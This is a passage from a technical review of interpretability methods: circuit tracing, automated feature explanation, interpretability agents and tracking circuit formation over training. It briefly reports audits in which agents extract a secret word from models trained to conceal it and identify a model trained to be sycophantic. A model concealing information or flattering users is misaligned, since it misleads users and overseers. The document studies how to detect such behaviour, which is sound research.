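Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a transcoder is not guaranteed to find the original mechanism. They try to reduce this risk by training the transcoder on varied text and making it match every layer instead of only the final answer. They also treat each graph as a hypothesis to test on the original model. However, their tests are coarse, since they usually change whole supernodes at once and choose the range of layers that gives the largest effect. Some agreement between the graph's predictions and the model is also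 automatic, because their procedure holds activations at the predicted values up to the layer where the intervention ends. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer, which this procedure does not fix in advance.

### Circuits from ordinary neurons

Learned features would be unnecessary if neurons were good enough units for tracing computation. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons underrated neurons for two reasons.

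The first is that the comparisons used the wrong quantities, because most of the "neurons" in Marks and colleagues' work were entries in the output vectors of heads and MLP layers, or in the residual stream. An MLP layer's actual neurons come one step before its output. The non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, which favors individual neurons taking on particular roles during training. The second matrix then mixes the neurons, and nothing similar favors particular roles for the entries of the result. On the same agreement tasks in Llama 3.1 8B, circuits made of actual neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs.

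The other reason is the attribution method. Averaged gradients still made neurons look somewhat less sparse than features. Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, which treats the non-linear parts of the model as fixed at their values on the current prompt and computes gradients through the resulting linear model. This takes one backward pass instead of the ten used for averaging. With RelP, the neuron circuits were about as small as those from sparse autoencoders. On the order of 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice of verb. About 200 gave near-perfect faithfulness, and ablating those 200 removed almost all of the ability.

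A small set of neurons can still be hard to understand. When Arora and colleagues also selected the connections between neurons, they needed about 100,000 of them to reach over 80% faithfulness. On the Dallas question, their search returned 257 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and they chose 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and changing the activations of five of them altered Llama's answer as expected. In most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron could make Llama name the state instead of its capital.

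The route from Dallas through Texas to Austin appears in two different models and with two kinds of unit, which suggests that it is not an artefact of one dictionary. This is weaker evidence than it might seem, because Arora and colleagues knew the six groups when they chose their 23 neurons. Their follow-up, *ADAG* (2026), automates the grouping and the descriptions.

Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoder features were easier to interpret than neurons and gave better graphs. But they selected neurons only by an activation threshold, and Arora and colleagues object that this did not test gradient-based tracing on neurons. The results so far support trying neurons first, particularly for work on training, because neurons are present at every checkpoint, while applying a learned dictionary throughout training takes more computation.

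### Sparse models and sparse regression

Researchers can also change the model to make its circuits simpler. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) trains transformers in which most weights are zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. This makes a neuron's inputs much easier to trace, without a dictionary that might introduce errors. But the resulting circuit explains the specially trained model, which may not solve a task the same way as an ordinary one.

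*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents CircuitLasso, which finds the edges of a circuit without modifying the model. It replaces interventions with sparse regression, which predicts a unit's activation from those of earlier units across many inputs. A penalty like the one in a sparse autoencoder pushes most coefficients to zero, and the remaining ones indicate the edges. The method works with both neurons and learned features.

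The linear version of CircuitLasso made as many errors as EAP-IG in 11 of 16 test cases and differed by at most one edge in the other five, using a fraction of the computation. It added slightly fewer false edges per circuit (0.44 against 0.54) but missed slightly more true ones (1.90 against 1.65). A non-linear version was only marginally more accurate than the linear one and took 3.7 times as long.

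If two earlier units are always active together, regression on their activations cannot show which of them drives a later unit, but intervening on one while leaving the other alone can. CircuitLasso is therefore most useful for narrowing down the possible edges before testing them with patching.

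## Using language models to explain what components do

After a search has located the parts of a circuit, someone still has to explain what each part does. The strictest progress measures, such as restricted loss, depend on that explanation. Since 2023, researchers have used language models for some of this work.

### One neuron at a time

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used a fixed procedure to have GPT-4 explain all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2.

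1. **Explain.** GPT-4 reads passages that activate the neuron, along with the activations, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
2. **Simulate.** Given only the description and a passage, GPT-4 predicts the neuron's activation at each token.
3. **Score.** The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. It is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion and around 0 if they have nothing to do with each other.

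Suppose the true activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 10, 0 and 5. The description covers the third token but not the fifth, so GPT-4 predicts 0, 0, 8, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.875, even though the description misses one of the two tokens that activate the neuron.

The vast majority of explanations scored poorly. Over 1,000, or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI considered most of the neurons they described not very interesting. GPT-4's explanations were also worse than people's, and the method worked worse on larger models. Scores improved when GPT-4 thought of possible counterexamples and revised its explanation after seeing the neuron's activations on them.

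Even a good score shows only that the description matches when the neuron is active. Later layers might use a neuron that responds to full stops to capitalize the next word or to count sentences, and the same description would fit both. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4's explanations by checking whether each neuron responded to all texts about the stated concept and no others, and whether intervening on the neuron changed how the model handled that concept. Even for the explanations with the highest confidence, error rates were high and the interventions had little to no effect.

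### Scoring millions of features

Sparse autoencoder features are easier to describe than neurons, but there can be millions of them. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) presents a cheaper pipeline for explaining them. For each feature, Llama 3.1 70B reads 40 snippets of 32 tokens each, with the activating tokens marked, and writes an explanation. Explaining a million features this way costs about $200.

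Paulo and colleagues mainly changed how explanations are scored. A feature is inactive on almost all text, so predicting whether it is active at all matters more than predicting its exact strength, as simulation does. Researchers had also usually run simulation only on text that activates the feature, which does little to penalise descriptions that are far too broad. The new scoring tests whether another model can use an explanation to tell activating text from other text. In detection, the scoring model reads whole snippets and decides which ones activate the feature. In fuzzing, it sees snippets with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks are in the right places. An explanation that names the right word but the wrong context can do well on fuzzing and badly on detection, so it helps to run both.

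A faster method, embedding, uses a small model to turn the explanation and each snippet into vectors, then checks whether the activating snippets lie closer to the explanation than the other snippets do. The table compares the methods, with Llama 70B as the scoring model for the first three. The last column shows the rank correlation between each method's scores and human ratings of 81 explanations.

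| Scoring method | Cost per 100,000 features | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | $50 | 0.32 |

Fuzzing is the best value here, though scoring a feature with it still costs over thirty times as much as explaining it. Scores are typically moderate. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) used these tests on its own features and found median accuracies of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing. Guessing would score 0.5 with equal numbers of activating and other snippets, as in Paulo and colleagues' tests.

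The choice of examples also affects the explanation. If the explainer is given only the snippets that activate a feature most strongly, it writes a precise description that fails on weaker activations, and a researcher who scores the description on only the strongest snippets won't notice the failure. Using snippets from the whole range of activations can make the description too vague to be useful.

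Some features are hard to explain from the input at all. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words to do with reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description, and its detection score was only 0.6. For such features they introduced intervention scoring. They strengthen the feature while the model writes, then give a scoring model the result. The score is the average of

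log *p*(explanation | altered text) − log *p*(explanation | ordinary text),

which is positive if the altered text makes the explanation more likely. A strong enough push can make the model repeat one word, and that is trivially easy to explain, so they compare only interventions of equal strength, measured by KL divergence. Features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test on average, so some apparently meaningless features may just need a description of their effects.

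### Grouping the features in a graph

Even after each feature has been explained, a person must still sort the features into groups before an attribution graph makes sense. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, estimate that annotating one graph takes a researcher one to two hours, and they use GPT-5 mini to do it instead. The model first describes every feature in the pruned graph. It then names groups among the 50 most influential features, assigns the other features in batches, merges duplicate groups and drops irrelevant ones. Annotating a graph with 40 to 80 features costs about five cents.

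The comparison used 15 graphs of Gemma-2-2B that people had annotated. In one test, a language model had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to a described group. It succeeded 67% of the time with human groups and 81% with automatic groups made from the top 50 features. When it had to pick out text that activates a group, it scored about 82% with both kinds. With every feature included, the automatic groups reached 93% on the first test. That figure probably overstates their quality, because the wrong options come from ungrouped features, and a method that groups nearly everything relevant leaves only options that are easy to rule out.

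A more convincing test used 100 questions like the one about Dallas, where the model must first work out the state or country. The pipeline found a group for this middle step in 97 of them. Switching the group off lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling its activation raised that probability. On arithmetic, however, the labels were too coarse to capture the known structure. The pipeline ignores much of what a person would use to read the graph, namely each feature's layer and position and all the edges between features.

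Low cost also allows searches that no one would do by hand. Patel and colleagues annotated the graphs of 1,000 Wikipedia snippets and had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting each was. They read the ten that passed this filter and found two worth reporting. In one, the model continues the prompt "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork of the Flathead River". River features are active when it predicts "Fork", although the prompt never mentions water, so the model seems to have represented the river before writing that word.

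### An agent that tests its guesses

In all these pipelines, people decide in advance what information the language model will receive. An agent instead chooses an experiment, runs it with software tools, and uses the result to choose its next step. Khan and colleagues built an agent called HYVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain), which explains an already located circuit one component at a time.

1. **Observe.** HYVE plans what to look at, such as a head's attention pattern, writes and runs the code, and summarises the result.
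2. **Hypothesise.** It proposes a role for the component, using the observations and a few examples of the task's inputs and outputs.
3. **Validate.** It plans an intervention, states which result would support or refute the hypothesis, runs the code and decides. After a refutation it returns to step 2 with the failed hypothesis on record.

HYVE gets up to three rounds per component and five attempts to run its code at each stage. If no hypothesis survives, it keeps the last one as tentative. Once it has covered every component, it assigns each one a role from a list of five and infers what task the whole circuit performs. It doesn't receive the list until then, so the list can't influence its hypotheses.

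HYVE did this well on the program that computes what fraction of the symbols so far are *x*. It observed that the first MLP layer's output differed in size between *x* and other symbols, and hypothesised that the layer detects *x*. It planned to swap the layer's activations between *x* positions and other positions and check whether the fractions changed as if the symbols themselves had been swapped, which would test the whole hypothesis. By contrast, on a task about spotting spam words, HYVE proposed that an MLP layer gathers information from earlier tokens, which an MLP layer can't do by itself, and then planned a test that ignored this part of the claim.

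To grade HYVE, Khan and colleagues built AgenticInterpBench by annotating 163 components in 84 of the small InterpBench transformers, whose true circuits come from known programs. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each graded every description as wrong (0), partly right (½) or right (1), and the lower grade counted. These grades agreed well with human judges' grades on a sample. The last column of the table shows human ratings, from 0 to 2, of how well the planned experiments for 17 components would test the hypotheses.

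| Model running HYVE | Role | Description | Task | Code that ran | Test plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 52% | 1.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 93% | 1.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 80% | 1.41 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 62% | 0.71 |

The role scores are weaker evidence of understanding than the description and task scores. Of the 163 components, 72 have the role "mapper", so giving every component that label would score 0.44. The counts suggest that three of the roles belong to MLP layers and two to attention heads. If so, labelling every MLP layer a mapper and every head an "aggregator" would score 0.64 without any experiments, which is close to Qwen's result.

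Most failures came from validation. On the same 17 components, the three stronger models' hypotheses almost always followed from their observations, with an average rating of 1.94 out of 2. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, but nearly half its code failed to run, while Claude ran its code reliably but planned weaker tests. Many of the errors were simple coding mistakes, such as arrays of the wrong shape or positions off by one because of the token that marks the start of a text. Better software tools could prevent those mistakes, but not tests that miss part of the hypothesis.

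Khan and colleagues also tried HYVE on a ten-component circuit that Llama-3-8B, a naturally trained model, uses to add three numbers. The circuit has backup heads. Some of its components also look important under the logit lens, because they seem to contain the answer, but make little difference when patched. The logit lens converts a layer's activations directly into scores for the next token, as if no later layers existed.

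Claude described eight components correctly and two partly. GPT-5.4 got six right, three partly right and one wrong. Gemini, which had the highest description and task scores on the benchmark, got one right, two partly right and seven wrong, mostly because it treated signs of the answer as proof that a component helped produce it. Ten components in one circuit are too few to rank the models, but Gemini's result shows that a good score on small, tidy circuits guarantees little about performance on a real one.

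### How much the experiments add

When Khan and colleagues removed HYVE's validation stage, which prevented the agent from running experiments, task accuracy fell by 1 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model. Removing the separate observation stage lowered it by 2 to 18 points. Without validation, Claude still identified 65% of tasks, so a good first guess accounts for much of the score.

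Claude Code, a general programming agent, also attempted 31 of the tasks, with the same underlying model as HYVE but no prescribed workflow. It identified the task as often as HYVE did (0.767) but did worse on roles and descriptions. It intervened on the network in only 15 of the 31 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in the other four it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network. The task scores don't show that about half of the answers lacked any causal evidence.

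*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) compares two systems more directly, on six published circuits with between 8 and 64 components each. The first is an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 that could patch activations, use the logit lens, inspect attention patterns and write its own prompts. In each round it considered three to five hypotheses and chose the next experiments. It made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 per component. In the second system, the same model received a fixed set of results from the same tools and wrote its explanation in a single pass.

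The agent did no better overall than the single pass, but Haklay and colleagues point out that it worked more like a researcher. For example, while studying the sentences about Mary and John, it tried a prompt about a company and a client to see whether a head depended on people's names. Their grading gave no credit for this. That is a fair complaint about the grading, but better experiments should produce better explanations at least sometimes.

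Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, report a clear benefit from repeated testing. Their agent starts with a one-pass explanation of a feature and writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. It then scores the explanation on seven measures, including detection and fuzzing, and revises it to improve its lowest scores. After up to four revisions, a revised explanation ranked best for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet.

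But the comparison is between one original explanation and up to four revisions. If all five were equally good, a revision would come first 80% of the time. The rates for Gemini and Claude are close to that, and with GPT-4o mini the original won more often than chance. The win rates are therefore weak evidence that a typical revision improves an explanation.

Individual cases are more encouraging. One feature was first described as being about knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting, but the agent found that it responds to informal French. The agent can also report that a feature has no single explanation. It marked one feature in Gemma as polysemantic because two explanations held up, one about code and equations and the other about medical research.

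### The problem with published answers

Haklay and colleagues graded their two systems by asking GPT-5 to match each explanation to one of the roles in the original paper. This method treats the published roles as correct. For head 2.6 of Pythia-160M, the published role in the indirect-object task was "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 pieces of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. A system that rejected the label would have lost marks, even though it may have been correct.

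They found a similar problem in a larger circuit, from a task where LLaMA-7B has to remember which object is in which box. The original paper concluded that a large group of heads fetches the object's name, but several of those heads did not do so consistently. A head may behave differently on different inputs, in which case no single label is fully correct.

The language model may also have memorised the published answer. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the indirect-object circuit, it listed individual heads and their roles without running anything. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of having memorised the circuit. This would have been easy to miss, because during the analysis Claude never indicated that it recognised the task, most of its explanations used different terms from the paper's, and it did not reproduce the paper perfectly. For the box task, Claude showed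 no direct recall but could guess an algorithm much like the published one. Few circuits have published explanations, and most of those concern simple behaviours, so an informed guess can come close to the published explanation.

To see how far Claude relied on memory, they mixed the experimental results with scrambled versions of themselves. If α is the share of scrambled data, Claude received

(1 − α) × real result + α × scrambled result.

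An agent working from memory alone should do equally well at any α. Both systems got much worse above α = 0.7, so they were using the evidence. Below that, their scores barely changed, either because the pattern was still visible through the noise or because the systems filled the gaps from memory. The test can't distinguish these explanations.

Khan and colleagues avoided most of this problem by using circuits with no published analysis and leaving out the two indirect-object circuits in InterpBench. For the Llama case, they chose a circuit from a paper published after the reported training cut-offs of the models they tested. Newer models may well have been trained on that paper, so this kind of benchmark needs new circuits as models are replaced.

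### Checking roles by swapping heads

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no human answers. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely affect the model. For each pair of heads, they swap the query and key matrices, which determine which tokens a head attends to, and separately the value and output matrices, which determine what it copies from them. They measure how much each swap changes the next-token predictions using the Jensen–Shannon distance, a symmetric measure based on KL divergence. They define the distance between the heads as the average of the two results.

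They then check whether heads that a system has grouped together are closer to each other than to heads in other groups. For one head, let *a* be its average distance to the rest of its own group and *b* its average distance to the nearest other group. Its silhouette score is

(*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*).

With *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.5, the score is 0.6. A negative score means the head fits better in another group. The table gives the average score for several ways of grouping the heads in five of the circuits.

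| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | Single pass, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems beat random grouping, and again neither consistently beat the other. Results varied a lot between runs, and the best single run sometimes matched or beat the published groups. A researcher could therefore run a system many times and keep the groups with the highest score. In four of the five circuits, groups with higher scores also agreed more with the published ones. In the fifth, the Pythia circuit with the doubtful previous-token head, score and agreement were almost unrelated.

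The swap test checks only the grouping, so the score doesn't change if a system correctly groups three heads but describes their shared job wrongly. It also can't handle a head that is the only one of its kind, and Haklay and colleagues applied it only to attention heads. The test would work best alongside interventions that test the description itself.

### Agents that decide where to look

So far a person has chosen the circuit or feature to explain. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's second agent instead searches for features that match a request such as "find features for Spanish". It collects prompts in several languages, records every feature's activation on each prompt, and uses statistical tests to find features that are much more active in one language than in the others. A language model then screens these candidates and keeps 0.2% to 4%. The remaining features were significantly more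 active on new prompts of the requested kind than on random prompts, for five language families, code and mathematics.

The same method works on neurons. In one of OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, it recovered neurons that researchers had earlier matched by hand to parts of Python syntax. But the method needs labeled prompts, so someone has to know which distinction to look for.

*Circuit Oracle* (Tan, Kabir and colleagues, 2026) uses agents to explore an attribution graph and answer a question in ordinary language, such as whether a prediction depends on spurious features. Spurious features happen to correlate with the right answer in the data, like gender in the biographies of professors and nurses. The agents follow connections through the graph over several steps and can strengthen or weaken features to test an idea. Each new kind of question needs only written instructions and suitable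 tools, with no extra training.

Circuit Oracle did as well as or better than task-specific methods that don't use the graph, both at finding spurious features and at extracting a secret word from models trained to conceal it. Both tasks have answers that can be checked independently, which makes them better tests than agreement with a published explanation. But they don't require a full account of the mechanism. An agent can find the secret word, for example, without learning how the model conceals it.

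### What newer models can do

All the agents above ran on models that have since been surpassed. The most striking results with newer models come from giving a language model a network's weights directly, without first choosing components. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, gave GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of a small game-playing network, and it identified the game as Breakout without any tools. It did the same for networks that played Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway.

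The software engineer Sean Goedecke doubts that this takes unusual skill. In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (2026), he notes that the network's inputs came with labels such as "agent" and "moving objects", and that each input corresponded to a square of the game's grid. Three lines of code produce a heatmap of the first layer's weights, and a person could recognise most of the games from it. In the heatmap for Breakout, for example, the player's possible positions form a line along the bottom.

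*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 took a similar shortcut with small image classifiers. A network with 32 × 32 inputs and ten outputs looks, from its shape alone, like a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. When the researchers shuffled the order of the ten classes, Claude still found which outputs the network treated alike, but every pair of classes it named was wrong. It had read some structure from the weights and taken the class names from what it knew about CIFAR-10. Claude Opus 4.1 could have relied on prior knowledge in much the same way with the indirect-object circuit.

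The size of the network also matters. In *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), Liu and Yang found that Astra read networks of 353 weights reliably without tools but did worse at 3,457. A language model has at least hundreds of millions of weights, so reading them all directly is not a realistic replacement for circuit search.

Astra did much better when it could run experiments. In *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), Takehi and colleagues gave it two versions of Gemma 3 270M, one trained to be sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree with the user. Astra failed to identify the sycophantic version in all four attempts when it had only the weights. When it could write its own prompts and inspect the attention patterns, it was right for all three pairs it tried. Guessing would get all three right one time in eight.

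Repairing a fault gives stronger evidence than naming one, because the repair fails if the diagnosis is wrong. Qwen3.5-0.8B tended to get stuck repeating itself, and Astra traced the problem to a small set of weights. Takehi and colleagues report that changing 0.016% of the model's weights raised its score on the mathematics test MATH-500 from 7.9% to 48.1%. Goedecke objects that the model wasn't bad at mathematics and only needed to stop looping. That makes the gain in mathematical ability less impressive, but interpretability researchers would still want a system that can find and fix the cause of a particular behaviour.

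*Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) reports the largest test of this kind. Astra could run each network up to 50 times, and it solved 1,218 of 1,461 problems (83%), including all 448 that could be solved from the weights alone. Nearly all its failures involved trained weights and real data it hadn't seen. In the failures that the paper analyses, Astra had relied on unchecked false assumptions, a weakness that HYVE also showed with older models. On 30 problems from the tasks where Astra did worst, its successor, Astra 6.2, was far more accurate and also outperformed Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon.

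## Measuring how a known circuit forms during training

To turn a located circuit into a progress measure, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved during training. At each checkpoint, they run the model on the prompts for the behaviour, once with everything outside the circuit ablated and once with only the circuit ablated. The loss from the first run corresponds to restricted loss in the addition network, and the loss from the second corresponds to excluded loss.

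Suppose the behaviour is choosing between two names. Early in training the model guesses, so its loss is about 0.69 with or without the ablations. Later, the loss might be 0.1 for the full model, 0.2 with only the circuit, and 1.5 without the circuit. The model then relies mostly on the circuit to choose the name. If the loss without the circuit were only 0.15, other parts of the model, such as backup heads, could do the same job. The gap between the full model's loss and the loss without the circuit is the measure to track, because a language model usually has no memorised answers that keep the loss low at the start.

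*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) turns the same two ablations into two scores, normalised faithfulness and "kill", which is 1 when removing the circuit has the same effect as patching every candidate component. The paper also removes each circuit while the model does other tasks, to check whether the damage is specific to the original task. Scores like these become unstable at checkpoints where the model can't do the task yet, because they divide by almost zero.

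Both loss curves have been measured for small networks trained on a single task. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) is the closest match in a language model, but it keeps or removes learned features instead of whole components. Other studies of language models use one of the two ablations, or score how strongly a head performs a known function.

### From addition to other operations

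*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended restricted and excluded loss from modular addition to other finite groups. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone without leaving the set. Addition modulo 113 is one example. Another is S₅, the 120 ways of reordering five objects. In S₅, the order of operations matters. Swapping the first two objects and then the second and third gives a different result from making the same swaps in the reverse order.

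The network receives two elements *a* and *b* and has to output their combination *ab*. Its algorithm uses representations, which assign a matrix ρ(*a*) to each element *a* so that ρ(*a*)ρ(*b*) = ρ(*ab*).

1. The embeddings turn *a* and *b* into ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*).
2. The MLP layer multiplies them to get ρ(*ab*).
3. For each candidate *c*, the output matrix computes the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(*ab*)ρ(*c*⁻¹), where *c*⁻¹ undoes *c*. The trace is largest when *c* = *ab*, because the product is then the identity matrix.

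For modular addition, the matrices are 2 × 2 rotations and the trace is 2cos(wₖ(*a*+*b*−*c*)), so the rotation algorithm is a special case.

The main S₅ network used two representations. The "sign" representation is 1 or −1, depending on whether the reordering takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the "standard" representation uses 4 × 4 matrices. Removing the sign part of the logits raised the network's loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 0.0006. Removing the standard part raised it to 7.23, and removing both raised it to 7.60, well above the 4.79 for guessing. Over training, the two measures showed the same phases as in the addition network, though with some overlap. In another run, the network grokked in two steps because it learned different representations at different times.

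Chughtai then automated the analysis and applied it to seven groups and two architectures, with four runs of each combination. In all 14 combinations, removing the algorithm made the average loss worse than guessing. Keeping only the algorithm gave average losses between 4 × 10⁻⁹ and 0.26. In six combinations this was higher than the full network's test loss, so the described algorithm leaves out something useful there. The gap was largest for transformers adding modulo 118 (0.26 against 1.7 × 10⁻⁷).

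One program could handle all these tasks because group theory gives the possible representations in advance. But group theory does not determine which of them a network will use. Across 50 runs on S₅, networks varied in which representations they used and how many, so the analyst still has to identify them from the trained network.

Many operations, such as *ab* + *b* or *a*² + *b*² modulo a prime, do not form a group. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer transformers on such operations modulo 97, usually with 30% of the pairs as training data. They proposed two measures that require a Fourier transform of a weight matrix but do not require knowing the model's algorithm.

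- **Fourier frequency density** is the share of coefficients that exceed half the largest one of their kind, sine or cosine. There are 48 frequencies modulo 97 and so 96 coefficients. If five sines and five cosines stand out, the density is 10/96, or about 0.10.
- **Fourier coefficient ratio** compares the sine and cosine at each frequency by dividing the smaller coefficient by the larger, then averages over frequencies. Coefficients of 4 and 1 give 0.25.

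At least one of the two measures, the density or the ratio, falls as the network groks, but which one depends on the operation. The density is the better indicator for addition, which uses only a few frequencies. The ratio is better for multiplication, which uses all frequencies about equally but uses cosines more than sines. This fits the later finding that multiplication networks use waves along the exponents, since such a wave spreads evenly over all the ordinary frequencies. Networks trained on *ab* + *b* show both patterns, while operations that the networks failed to grok show no clear pattern. Someone studying a new operation would therefore not know beforehand which measure to watch, or whether either would work.

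### Induction heads

The induction circuit is the best-known example of a language model circuit whose formation researchers have tracked. It continues a repeated sequence such as A B C A B with C. A previous-token head records at each position which token came just before. An induction head in a later layer attends to a position where the recorded token matches the current token, and copies the token at that position. In the example, the current token is B and the token recorded at the first C's position is also B, so the head copies C.

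*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) and Barez and colleagues both describe the original study, in which Olsson and colleagues (2022) examined 34 transformers. In those with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. Olsson and colleagues also measured how much the models gained from a longer context by comparing the loss at the 500th token of a text with the loss at the 50th. This gain rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 over the same period, while the overall training loss showed only a small bump.

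"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" tested whether induction heads cause in-context learning by changing the architecture so that previous-token information entered the attention computation directly. One-layer models then learned to use their context, which they otherwise don't do, and deeper models learned to do so earlier in training. This is stronger evidence than ablating heads in a trained model, because it shows that making the circuit easier to form makes the ability appear earlier.

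A matching score takes less compute to track the circuit. It measures how much a head attends to the position an induction head should attend to. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) used 2,000 random sequences of the form … A B … A. The score is the attention from the second A to B, divided by the attention B would get if the head spread its attention evenly. Xu counted heads that scored over 50. In a sequence of 256 tokens, a score of 50 means that B gets about a fifth of the head's attention.

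Xu scored every head at ten checkpoints in each of three models: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters at a time. Two-thirds of the final induction heads already qualified within the first 0.3% to 2% of training. But the early and final circuits shared only about a third of their combined heads, which is possible if many early heads later drop out. For example, if the final circuit has 12 heads, an early circuit could contain eight of them plus 12 others, so the two would share 8 of 24 heads.

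Ablation showed that some of the heads that dropped out were still needed to continue repeated sequences. These had become duplicate-token heads, which find earlier copies of the current token. Others had become attention sinks, which attend mostly to the first token whatever the text, and they no longer contributed to copying. A matching score therefore misses working parts of the circuit, so ablating the heads at a few checkpoints is a sensible check before trusting the curve.

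*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) measures one part of the circuit at a time. At each checkpoint, it replaces the attention pattern of either the previous-token head or the induction head with a perfect one and computes the loss. If perfecting one pattern greatly reduces the loss, the remaining parts already work well.

A jump in one part's curve does not prove that this part held the others back, because parts that train together affect each other's learning. In a toy model with three interacting parts, the measure for a single part changed suddenly even with the other two set to their final values. To test whether a part held the others back, the study also fixed parts in their finished form *during* training, which it calls clamping. Barez and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which many heads developed induction behaviour gradually, but their combined effect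 produced a sharp transition.

### The same algorithm in different heads

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) ran a new circuit search at every checkpoint instead of tracing one circuit back through training. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, each with 154 public checkpoints over 300 billion training tokens. The tasks were indirect-object identification, Greater-Than, subject-verb agreement and gendered pronouns. At each checkpoint, they scored the edges with EAP-IG and looked for the smallest circuit that reached at least 80% of the full model's performance.

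They then scored how strongly the heads in each circuit played known roles. In most models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens of training, and the Greater-Than ability followed immediately. Name movers appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the models learned the indirect-object task. The timing was similar across sizes, and beyond a certain size larger models did not learn sooner. The models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters learned the indirect-object task about as fast as the 160-million-parameter model, and more slowly than the sizes in between.

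The heads that filled these roles kept changing, while task performance stayed stable throughout. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one at 30 billion. Head 5.9 was the main successor head, which takes an item such as "11" and promotes "12". It lost this role near the end of training, just as head 11.0 took over.

To test whether the algorithm also stayed the same, Tigges and colleagues divided the indirect-object circuit into three steps and used path patching to measure how much each step depended on the expected kind of head. Each step's score is the effect of ablating those heads divided by the effect of ablating everything that could feed into the step. For example, if ablating the heads that direct the name movers lowers the logit difference by 1.5, and ablating everything before the name movers lowers it by 2, the score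 is 75%. Scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. They did not shift noticeably when heads changed roles.

This is good evidence that the algorithm persists, but it is little evidence of how it forms, because Tigges and colleagues computed these scores only after every type of head had appeared in the circuit. Their 80% requirement also fixes faithfulness in advance, so faithfulness cannot serve as a progress measure in this design. Circuit size could vary, but it followed no clear pattern over training.

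A more promising approach is to define the circuit by its roles, and at each checkpoint to find and ablate the heads that currently fill each role. *What Should Data Teach?* (2026) supports this approach: it reports that the top-ranked heads change while a circuit forms, but the relation between the roles stays constant.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) uses the removal half of the two-ablation method to track a circuit that labels new items from examples in the prompt, at six checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B and five of OLMo-2 7B. Both models already copied repeated labels at the first checkpoint. In the 1B model at that checkpoint, removing 16 duplicate-token heads lowered the margin in favour of the repeated label from +0.11 to −1.96.

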